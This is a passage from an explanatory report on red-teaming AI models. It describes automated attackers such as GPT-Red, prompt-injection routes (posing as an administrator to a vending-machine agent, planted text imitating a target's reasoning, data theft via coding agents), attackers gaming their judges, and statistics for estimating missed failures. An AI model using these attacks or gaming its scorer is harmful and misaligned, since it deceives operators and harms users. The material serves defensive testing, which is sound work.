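Each round of training starts with an ordinary task, such as finding information in a document. The program chooses a defender model to carry out the task, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. When it submits a final version, automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something a real outsider could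 not reach. Both models then learn from the outcome, with GPT-Red rewarded if the defender pursues the planted goal and the defender rewarded if it resists and finishes its original task.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths. No single attack beats them all, so the attacker has to probe each one for its particular weakness. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to its opponent. Training against varied defenders removes the incentive to repeat an attack, whereas a novelty bonus rewards the attacker for avoiding a strategy that would otherwise earn a high reward.

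To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI reused scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still, succeeding in far more scenarios than the people. Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that this does not make GPT-Red universally better, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The comparison did not test the ability to find new scenarios, because the competition had already supplied the scenarios and goals, leaving only the attacks to invent.

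GPT-Red's skill carried over to settings it had not seen in training. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which customers talk to through a chat service. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In the price attack, it posed as a trusted administrator. Ten other unseen tasks involved stealing data through a coding agent. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept progressing on the hard ones.

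It also found a kind of attack that was new to its developers. The planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, so the target treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. Another research group found the same weakness at about the same time.

GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on jailbreaks aimed at harmful content. After OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against that model succeeded in the competition scenarios. A different attacker might succeed more often, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

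### New harms or new routes

A search can find a new harm, or a new way of causing a harm already on the list. Finding a new way is valuable because a developer who has blocked one way may believe the problem is solved, but it doesn't add to the list of harms. The table compares what people decide before each kind of search with what the search can add.

| Method | Decided in advance | What the search can add |
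|---|---|---|
| Reward for success alone (Perez and colleagues) | What the judge counts as a failure | A few strong routes |
| Novelty bonus | What the judge counts as a failure | Prompts with new wording, some of them new routes |
| Generated goals (Beutel and colleagues) | The general kind of goal | New routes, and perhaps goals that nobody had listed |
| Archive with a grid (Rainbow Teaming, *T-MAP*) | Every risk category and attack style | Working combinations of the two |
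| Groups by similarity (Shelar and Desell) | One category of harmful content | Routes that fit no list of styles |
| Goals described in words (Padmakumar and colleagues) | A description of each harm | Routes to harms that were not in the training |
| GPT-Red | The goals, and where the attack can go | New routes, including a new kind of attack |

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how well an automated attacker handles goals it wasn't trained on. They gave the attacker, a small model, written descriptions of harmful goals, and a larger model turned each description into examples and a scoring guide. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on familiar goals. On goals it had never seen, the rate rose from 21% to 29%, or to 38% for the best version. Such an attacker is useful to a team that has just identified a harm and wants to know where else it occurs, but someone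 still has to write the description.

Only the generated goals might reveal a harm that people overlooked, because a model that writes hundreds of goals may include one missing from the team's list. The pharmacist should therefore read the goals before the attacks begin and add any good ones to the list of harms. Even so, a model can't write a goal for a harm it can't predict. A search like this would have found GPT-4o's unexpected imitation of a user's voice only if a model had included it among the goals.

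Automated searches probably also produce new harms that nobody notices. Suppose an attacker tries to get a forged prescription, and the assistant refuses but mentions another customer's name. A judge looking only for forgeries will score the reply as a safe refusal, and the program will throw it away. The team should keep these replies and have a model list anything odd in them, as with the exploratory conversations.

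### When the judge is wrong

A trained attacker will exploit flaws in the scoring that a human tester might ignore, because a reply wrongly judged to be a failure earns the same reward as a real one. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the target had to avoid emojis and unusual symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. An attacker can also cheat by writing the harmful content into the prompt and asking only for a translation, so the researchers reject attacks that do this.

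Padmakumar and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained an attacker on one goal and used a simple detector's output directly as the reward. The attacks were less complex and the attacker gamed the detector more often. Using scoring guides for many different goals seemed to prevent this. They also found that the success rate for some unseen goals was zero because the model that expanded the goal descriptions had changed the goal, so the attacker pursued a different goal from the one the detector checked for. A team that looked only at the success rate might have concluded that the target was safe.

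Simple judges also make ordinary mistakes. Mitra's judge looked for phrases typical of refusals, and a check of 50 replies suggested that it was wrong about 12% of the time. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Language models are usually better judges. On 96 attacks, the scores from *T-MAP*'s judge had a correlation of 0.83 with human reviewers' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its correlation with other AI judges was higher, between 0.89 and 0.97. The models may share biases that people do not, so agreement among several AI judges is weaker evidence than it looks.

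Even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the pharmacy runs 10,000 attacks and 100 of them cause real failures. If the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies, it flags 90 real failures and 198 harmless replies.

- Real failures flagged: 90
- Harmless replies flagged: 2% of 9,900, or 198
- Share of flagged replies that are real failures: 90 out of 288, or 31%

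A pharmacist who takes two minutes over each flagged reply needs nearly ten hours to find the 90 failures. The 10 failures that the judge missed are much harder to find, because they are among 9,712 unflagged replies. A random sample of 200 would have about an 80% chance of containing none of them. The pharmacist should look first at replies that the judge scored just below the threshold, where mistakes are most likely.

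Headline figures can also mix different outcomes. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, by the security company Dreadnode, reports an attack success rate of 85% against Meta's Llama Scout model. But the model that judged the 674 attacks classed only 401 (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, with 20 as partial ones and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches the 573 attacks that the company counted as "findings", so 152 of these were apparently refusals. The judging model had also written the attacks. The company's software lets a person correct the judge's verdicts, and then recalculates every total.

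### Tools, cost and the division of work

A team can start from existing tools. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, supplies attack strategies, converters that translate or disguise a prompt, and ways of scoring the replies. NVIDIA's garak scans a model with a catalogue of probes and matching detectors, and Promptfoo runs tests defined in a configuration file. These tools mostly supply attacks that somebody has already catalogued, so they are good for checking for known weaknesses, and they leave the team more time for other work.

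Dreadnode's software adds an AI agent that chooses the attacks after a person describes the aim in ordinary language. The Llama Scout test took about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. Dreadnode sells this kind of software and did not compare the agent's choices with an expert's, but the saving in labour is believable. Searches that evolve their attacks take longer. Each of Shelar and Desell's runs took 18 to 22 hours on one high-end processor to try 2,000 prompts. Very few organisations could afford to train something like GPT-Red.

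For most teams, though, people will cost more than computing. If writing, answering and judging an attack costs the pharmacy two cents, 10,000 attacks cost $200, which is probably less than it pays a pharmacist for ten hours. Doubling the number of attacks makes little sense if nobody has time to read the results. A better use of the computing is to let the attacker revise its drafts. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that learned from each attempt succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts.

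Planting false leaflets in the pharmacy's store is the obvious attack to automate, because prompt injection has a clear goal and a program can often check whether it worked. Setting up an automated search might take ten of the security specialist's 35 hours, leaving 25 for reading the results and for work the search doesn't cover. GPT-Red, for example, usually receives a fixed place to insert its text, so somebody still has to find out who could put a false leaflet into the store.

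To test for missing warnings, the pharmacists should write the first 20 or so conversations and decide what an adequate warning contains. A program can then vary the medicines, customers and wording, and the pharmacists can spend their remaining hours on replies that the judge flagged or nearly flagged. As with human testers, the team should keep a record of the exact instructions it gives the attacker.

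Exploratory testing should stay mainly with people. A short automated run in the first days will expose the judge's mistakes while they are still easy to fix. The long automated run should wait until the exploratory testers have reported, so that the grid can include a row for patient confusion and for anything else they have named.

A person should also attack some of the cells that remain empty. A cell may be empty because the assistant resists those attacks well, but also because the attacker model is bad at writing them or its own safety training stops it from trying. *T-MAP* used an attacker with relatively weak safety training, and its success may depend partly on that choice. If a pharmacist can cause failures in three of five empty cells within an hour, the team should replace the attacker model before treating empty cells as evidence that the assistant is safe.

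## Estimating what has been missed and deciding when to stop

The pharmacy's team now has a sorted list of failures and a shrinking budget. It needs to know how many types of failure it has not found, how many customers will encounter one of them, and whether another week of testing is worth the money. Red-teaming reports often include a "coverage" figure, but "coverage" has at least three meanings, and two of them do not help with any of these questions.

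### Three meanings of coverage

Some reports give coverage as the share of listed categories in which testers got a result. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses six categories and counts one as covered when at least one attack in it scores above a threshold, so its 100% coverage means at least one success in each. The share of filled cells in an archive grid is a similar measure.

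Other reports measure how varied the attacks were. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated tool for attacking AI agents, sorts confirmed vulnerabilities into *K* categories and calculates their normalised entropy:

−Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *K*

Here *p* is each category's share of the findings. The result is 1 if the findings are spread evenly and 0 if they all fall into one category. Forty findings divided equally among four categories score 1, while 37 in one category and one in each of the others score about 0.25. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead counts jailbreaks after discounting those built from the same components. Four equally weighted jailbreaks count as two if they are two pairs of duplicates and the pairs share no components.

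Neither kind of figure can show what the list omits, because both are calculated from categories already on it. Entropy rewards a team for finding rare categories, as *ASPIRE* points out, but only if they are among the *K*.

The third meaning is the share of all failure types that the team has found. To calculate it, the team has to estimate how many types it has not found. The types that turned up only once or twice are good evidence for this estimate. There are probably few types left to find if nearly every type has appeared many times, but many more if most have appeared once.

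### The chance that the next test shows something new

Suppose the pharmacy's team runs 1,000 test conversations chosen at random from a realistic mix of customers and questions, and finds 15 failure types. Six appear once, four appear twice, and five appear more than twice.

The *unseen mass* is the probability that the next test shows a failure type not seen so far. The standard way to estimate it is the Good–Turing method, which Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, traces to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes during the Second World War. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of tests:

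6 / 1,000 = 0.6%

To see why this works, suppose that each conversation has a probability *p* of showing a particular type, whatever happened in the others. The chance that *n* conversations all miss that type is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they do miss it, it adds *p* to the unseen mass. The expected unseen mass after *n* tests is therefore the sum, over all types, of

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the team had run *n* + 1 tests, a type would appear exactly once if one test showed it and the other *n* did not, which has probability (*n* + 1)*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number seen once, and dividing by *n* + 1 gives exactly the sum above. *Forking* (2026) sets out this identity in a study of how language models overfit their training data. The team has only *n* tests, so its estimate is slightly too high on average, but with 1,000 tests this hardly matters.

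Leaving out each of the 1,000 conversations in turn also shows this without algebra. Exactly six of them contain a failure that would have been new to a team that had seen only the other 999.

If customers' conversations match the tests, about 60,000 out of 10 million would show a type never seen in testing. Those 60,000 conversations might involve five new types or five thousand.

Six is a small number to base a forecast on. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% range from almost zero to about 1.3%, or up to 130,000 of the 10 million conversations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are, but at 95% confidence it allows an error of about 16 percentage points after 1,000 tests. Reducing that to half a point would take about a million tests.

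Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose the same fraction as a guide to releasing software and call it a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect. It is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 user encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true figure in only 53% of samples. A cautious team should therefore plan around the 1.3% rather than the 0.6%.

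### How many types are missing

A method devised by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of missing types from the types seen once and twice. Suppose for a moment that all the rare types are equally common, each appearing λ times on average in 1,000 tests. The numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice will then be roughly in the ratio

1 : λ : λ²/2

Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. The estimated number of missing types is therefore

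(types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 6² / (2 × 4) = 4.5

This is a lower bound because some rare types are rarer than others. The rarest add to the number missing but hardly ever appear even once, so the data contain almost no evidence of them. The pharmacy's team has found 15 of at least 19.5 types, or at most about 77%.

The total may not be finite. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites an argument by Spring and Illari that the undiscovered vulnerabilities in software are effectively unlimited, and adds that new code keeps creating more. Even so, the unseen mass can shrink towards zero if the remaining types are rare enough. The unseen mass is also closer than the total to what the pharmacy needs to know. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

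### Comparing two teams

Another way to estimate the total is to have two teams test the same system independently and see how much their findings overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals in one catch and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose the first team finds 20 failure types and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 15 types are half of the total, so there are 30 in all:

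20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 different types, which leaves 5. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives 29.5.

The method assumes that a failure found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is rarely true, because some failures are so easy to find that everyone finds them. Suppose there are 75 types of failure. Nine are so obvious that both teams find them. Of the 66 hard ones, the first team finds 11 and the second finds 6, with one in common. The teams have again found 20 and 15 types, with 10 in common, so they again estimate that 5 remain, when 50 actually do.

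Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the person comparing the lists misses five matches because the findings are worded differently, the overlap falls to five and the estimated total doubles to 60. Dividing the work also raises the estimate. If pharmacists test doses while a security specialist attacks the leaflets, their findings will barely overlap, however few failures are left. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem with two lists of citations. Authors could cite a result by its label or its name and seldom needed both, so the lists overlapped much less than independent lists would have.

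The method can fail badly when two logs lose records in the same outages, as an experiment with AI agents shows. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded sessions while repeatedly shutting down the programs that forwarded the agents' logs, so that some actions went unrecorded. A separate ledger held the true number. Theodoro excluded 23 runs because of technical faults. In the remaining 277, the 95% interval contained the true number 269 times when the logs were combined with a record of the system's final state, but only 10 times when the estimate used two logs that lost records in the same outages. The two-log estimate was about 54 actions too low on average, and the output gave no warning of this.

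Two teams of pharmacists with the same training tend to miss the same problems. The pharmacy would learn more by comparing its red team's findings with complaints from customers in a small pilot, because customers probably overlook different things.

### What software testers have learned

Böhme's STADS framework ("software testing as discovery of species") was designed for fuzzers, programs that find bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme compares each input to an animal caught in a forest, and each kind of behaviour it produces to a species. He used the Good–Turing and Chao estimates to work out how much behaviour a fuzzer had not yet triggered.

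In one trial, a fuzzer called AFL tested a library that reads image files. Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 only twice. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million, and AFL had found an estimated 78% of all the paths it could reach. After 24 hours, the estimated chance was below one in a million and the estimated share was about 98%.

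AFL's own display gave the opposite impression. The time since the last new path was 18 minutes at 12 hours but only 31 seconds at 24 hours, so someone relying on it might have stopped at 12 hours but continued at 24. Böhme found that this time could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

The estimates of the total were less reliable. The 78% figure implied a total of about 6,370 paths, but after a week Böhme's estimate was 5,408, so Chao's "lower bound" can be too high in a single run. Böhme also ran ten campaigns of 100 hours on each of six programs. For one of them, which reads XML files, the estimate after six hours implied a total of about 8,850 paths, but by 800 hours AFL had found 10,846 on average.

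Some campaigns seemed to have finished, then suddenly began finding more. AFL might find almost nothing new for hours until it happened to try an input containing a particular value that the program checked for, which let it reach a new region of code. Red teams should expect the same when a tester discovers a new kind of jailbreak or first thinks of uploading a photograph.

The estimated totals came within 10% of the reference figure in the first 12 hours for four of the six programs, and took 48 hours for the other two. But the reference figure was what the same campaigns indicated after 100 hours, not an independently known total. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, identify this lack of known totals as a general problem. They propose testing 12 estimators on artificial programs built to have a known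 total. They would also run the estimators on 32 real programs, grouping the same data into shorter or longer periods, which should not change the estimated total.

### Blind-spot mass

The pharmacy can also ask which situations it has barely tested, whether or not they have produced a failure. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. If that number is one, blind-spot mass is the unseen mass, calculated for situations instead of failure types. If the number is five, blind-spot mass also includes situations with one to four examples.

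They applied the idea to data from wearable movement sensors and to records of 275 hospital admissions. In both, about 95% of the data fell into situations with fewer than five examples. That figure depends heavily on how finely they divided the data. Dividing one set of sensor recordings by the person's activity alone gave 14 situations. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same, and the 95% came from an even finer division.

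Pal and colleagues present their method as an application of Good–Turing, but they calculated these results from each situation's observed share of the data. A situation that never appeared had a share of zero, so it added nothing to the total. The 95% therefore reflects only situations that were thinly covered in their data, not those missing from it.

Nobody in this work tested a language model, but the same question applies well to one. The pharmacy could take a sample of real customer messages, sort them by medicine and kind of customer, and find what share fall into combinations it tested fewer than five times. Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each situation by how serious a failure there would be, so that an untested question about a baby's dose counts for more than one about opening hours.

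### Where red-teaming breaks the assumptions

All these estimates assume that tests are roughly random draws from a fixed population, but when red-teamers find something odd, they run it again and try variations. This is good practice, but it makes the estimates unreliable. If the pharmacy's team reruns each of its six one-off failures until it appears a second time, and records the reruns as ordinary tests, no type of failure will have been seen only once. The estimated unseen mass then falls from 0.6% to zero, even though the team has tested nothing new.

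Automated attackers that learn from their successes cause the same problem. Böhme's fuzzer also adapts to what it finds, and the resulting errors were largest early in a campaign, when it was changing fastest. A red team can avoid the problem by basing the estimate on a separate random sample that excludes reruns and deliberate attacks. At ten conversations an hour, human testers would need 100 hours to hold 1,000 conversations. That is half the pharmacy's budget, so a program would have to play most of the customers.

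An estimate from a random sample is reliable only to the extent that the sample resembles real use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas stress that the estimate describes whatever produced the sample. In fuzzing, a bug is "common" if the fuzzer often triggers it, whether or not users often would. If the simulated customers always write in clear English and one real customer in five does not, the 0.6% applies to at most four-fifths of conversations. Use also changes after release, so a sample that was once representative can become outdated.

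The estimate is even less informative about attackers, who search for failures deliberately. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits it to attackers with no more resources than the tester and no more efficient a fuzzer.

The estimates also leave out failures that the judge cannot recognise, since these will not appear even among the types seen once.

The most awkward assumption is that failure types exist independently of the person sorting them. Biologists broadly agree on what makes two beetles the same species, but a red team can split or merge its types at will. Suppose the pharmacy's sorter re-examines two of the types seen twice and decides that each combines two different mistakes. Each type then becomes two types seen once. The table shows the effect of this split, and of instead merging the six types seen once into three types seen twice. The figures are invented, and every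 row describes the same 1,000 conversations.

| Sorting | Types found | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen mass | Types missing (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 6 | 4 | 0.6% | 4.5 |
| Two types split | 17 | 10 | 2 | 1.0% | 25 |
| Six types merged into three | 12 | 0 | 7 | 0% | 0 |

The split raises the forecast for 10 million conversations from 60,000 to 100,000. Both figures are valid, because a team that draws finer distinctions is more likely to see something it would call new in the next conversation. But a team that wants to finish early can reach almost any target by merging types.

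Real data show the same sensitivity. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), one model attacked the same computer system 100 times and took 98 different paths. The estimated unseen mass is at least 96% if each path is a type, but close to zero if every successful break-in is the same type. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly asked language models to name mathematical theorems and estimated how many more they could have named. GPT-4o had named an estimated 59% of those it could name when only items with "theorem" in their name counted, and 40% when lemmas, laws and similar results counted too.

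*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the number of error categories depends on how finely the sorter divides them. It suggests thinking about types in terms of remedies, since one remedy often deals with several categories. For the pharmacy, two failures could count as the same type if one change would probably fix both. The sorter should write that rule down before testing begins, and a second person should sort a sample without seeing the first person's results. The team should then report the estimate for both a coarser and a finer sorting. If the two estimates lead to different decisions, the team does not yet have an answer.

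### Evidence from red-teaming itself

Nobody appears to have checked these estimates against a known total of failures in a generative AI system. Theodoro cites one use of capture-recapture to estimate how complete security audits were, but in those audits language models looked for flaws in web applications and were not themselves tested. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested their estimate only on simulated bugs. Li and colleagues worked with real language models, but had no true total for comparison because no one knows how many theorems a model could name.

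It is unclear how quickly discoveries of new failure types should slow down. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that within one fixed use, such as contract review, the number of known failure types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. On their cautious planning figure, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures. They also mention that growth might instead follow a power law, as in the study of vocabulary. With a typical exponent of 0.5, going from 15 types to 20 would take only about 1.8 times as many failures. Their evidence is final category counts from several collections of errors, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how the count grows within a single use.

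A red team could check its estimates against new conversations with little extra work. The pharmacy's team predicts from its first 1,000 random conversations that about six of the next 1,000 will show a type of failure it has not seen. If 25 do, the estimate was much too low, perhaps because the mix of conversations changed or the sorter became stricter. A developer could also train known failures into a test model, as *AuditBench* does to test AI investigators, and compare the estimate with the number planted. The developer would then know the true total, although planted failures may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

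### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget is spent. This is easy to plan for and hard to manipulate, because how testers sort failures doesn't change when the money runs out. But it gives no estimate of what testing has missed. Three other rules use the findings, and the table applies them to an invented record of the pharmacy's 1,000 random conversations.

| Conversations so far | New types in the last 250 | Types seen once | Unseen mass | Worst new type |
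|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 7 | 5 | 2.0% | Severe |
| 500 | 4 | 6 | 1.2% | Moderate |
| 750 | 2 | 5 | 0.7% | Minor |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 0.6% | Severe |

A team that stops when a block of 250 produces fewer than three new types would stop after 750 conversations. So would a team that stops when the unseen mass falls below 1%. A team that stops when a block produces no severe new type would stop after 500. All three would miss the severe failure in the last block, which might be an adult's dose recommended for a child.

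Counting new types of failure per hour is popular because it needs no statistics, but the hours can be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a large bug-bounty exercise, had to use system logs and a survey to estimate how much time participants spent. The rate also falls when testers are tired or have run out of ideas, even if many failures remain. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) describes a similar danger in organisations, where new problems may stop appearing because people have stopped reporting them. If the rate drops, the pharmacy should bring in a new tester for a day before concluding that little is left to find.

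Sometimes the rate of discovery does not fall. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) tracked AI agents as they searched for security flaws, and in the runs it shows, the number of real flaws found rose at a fairly steady pace throughout. A team waiting for discoveries to slow would not have stopped. A final success rate does not show this pattern, so the team should plot its discoveries against the number of tests. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does this for attacks on AI agents, plotting the share of harmful goals achieved after each additional strategy. Two campaigns may reach the same final share with very different curves, and there is more reason to continue the one whose curve is still rising.

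The unseen mass is better than a rate per hour for estimating how much time and money more testing would take. At 0.6%, the team should expect to find the next new type after about 167 more random conversations. That would take a human tester nearly 17 hours, but it would cost only a few dollars if a program ran each conversation for two cents. If 300 conversations in a row show no new type, the team can be 95% confident that the chance of one in the next conversation is below about 1%. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* gives the general formula for this bound and warns that it does not show the list is complete. The team has to choose the 300 conversations in advance, because anyone who keeps testing long enough will eventually get 300 in a row with no new type.

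However, a rude reply and a fatal one count equally in the unseen mass. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 99% chance of being missed in 1,000 tests, yet would occur about 100 times in 10 million conversations. The severity of recent finds therefore deserves a lot of weight. If the last three new types were all trivial, that is mildly reassuring. If one could have killed somebody, the team has learned that its tests were missing failures of that kind, and it should search the surrounding area before doing anything else. Three finds are too few to establish a trend, so trivial finds are a much weaker reason to stop than a severe one is to continue.

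The pharmacy's budget should set the latest date for stopping. The team should stop earlier only if it has met three conditions that it wrote down at the start: it has tested every high-priority target, the last 250 random conversations have shown no severe new type of failure, and the upper end of the range for the unseen mass, not just the central estimate, is below a limit that the head of the online service has accepted. Suppose that limit is 1%. After 750 conversations, the team in the table has found no severe new type in the last 250, but the upper end is still above 1%, so it keeps testing. After 1,000, the upper end is 1.3% and a severe new type has just appeared. If the money runs out then, the team should report that it stopped for lack of funds while still finding severe failures. The pharmacy can then pay for more testing or launch the assistant without advice on children's doses.

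## Estimating how often a failure will occur in use

The pharmacy now has a list of ways its assistant can fail and a rough estimate of how many it has not found. Before launch it also needs to know how often each failure will happen to customers. It can't tell this from the number of successful attacks, because the testers were trying to make the assistant fail and held far fewer conversations than customers will.

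### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any conversation. If *p* is that chance, the probability of at least one failure in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs on average once in a million conversations, a team that runs 1,000 tests has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. The chance that it occurs at least once in a million conversations is 63%. A pharmacy whose system handles 10 million conversations should expect about ten failures.

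The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a team finds no failures. The chance of seeing none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A team that sees no failures in *n* random tests can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

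Ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million clean conversations, which would cost $60,000 at two cents each.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a program produced the 3,000 conversations by changing a few words in 30 scripts, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, and 30 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the upper limit after 3,000 conversations with no detected failures doubles to 0.2%.

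### The chance attached to a single input

A tester who gets one safe answer to a request has learned little about what answer the next person who sends it will get. The *elicitation probability* of an input is the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when it answers that input once. A probability far below 1% can still matter if many people send the input.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. With one answer per request, built from the model's most likely words, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The models' safety ranking also changed. Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000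 answers per request.

With so many answers, even rare judging errors can have a large effect. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge was probably wrong less often than that, because it flagged at least one answer to only 18% of the requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B. Still, the true rise for Llama may be somewhat smaller than the measured rise.

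Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make a version that gives harmful answers more often, then gave each harmful answer a weight. The weight is the chance that the original model would write that answer, divided by the chance that the altered one would. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's parameters, which the pharmacy does not have because it rents its model.

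Rewording a request can greatly change the probability that it elicits a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

A team with 1,000 test runs should use 1,000 different conversations if it wants to estimate the average failure rate, because repeating a conversation adds less information than running a new one. If it wants to know which inputs are most dangerous, it should run each suspicious input many times.

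Automated red-teaming deliberately searches for inputs that cause failures, so its success rate is not the failure rate for any natural population of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that also estimates the probability of failure. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates variations whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the most extreme tenth, and a fifth of the final group produces dangerous replies, the estimated probability that a random prompt produces one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

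Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4, write far too much. But a mathematical procedure assembled the prompts from tokens, and customers are unlikely to write anything similar. Eshra and colleagues say the results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

### Extending a line from the ten worst inputs

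A developer may want to forecast failures among a million inputs after testing only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to do this even when none of the thousand has produced a failure. Two of the quantities they forecast are particularly useful here.

*Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* inputs, which shows how reliable the best attack in the collection would be. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of the inputs produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

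1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If 10,000 inputs each have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of them produces the failure, is 63%. A developer who searched only for inputs that reliably cause the failure would miss this risk.

The forecasting method has four steps:

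1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test input.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier inputs.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one input in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

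The table shows an invented example with 1,000 test inputs. The ten highest scores range from about the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in rarity shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, which is a third in this example.

| Rarity of the input | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001% | Measured |
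| One in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Measured |
| One in 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 0.2% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1.7% | Forecast |

No test input had more than about a 0.01% chance of causing the failure, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 inputs will cause it about once in 60 attempts. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of a few standard patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the plot becomes nearly straight at the top.

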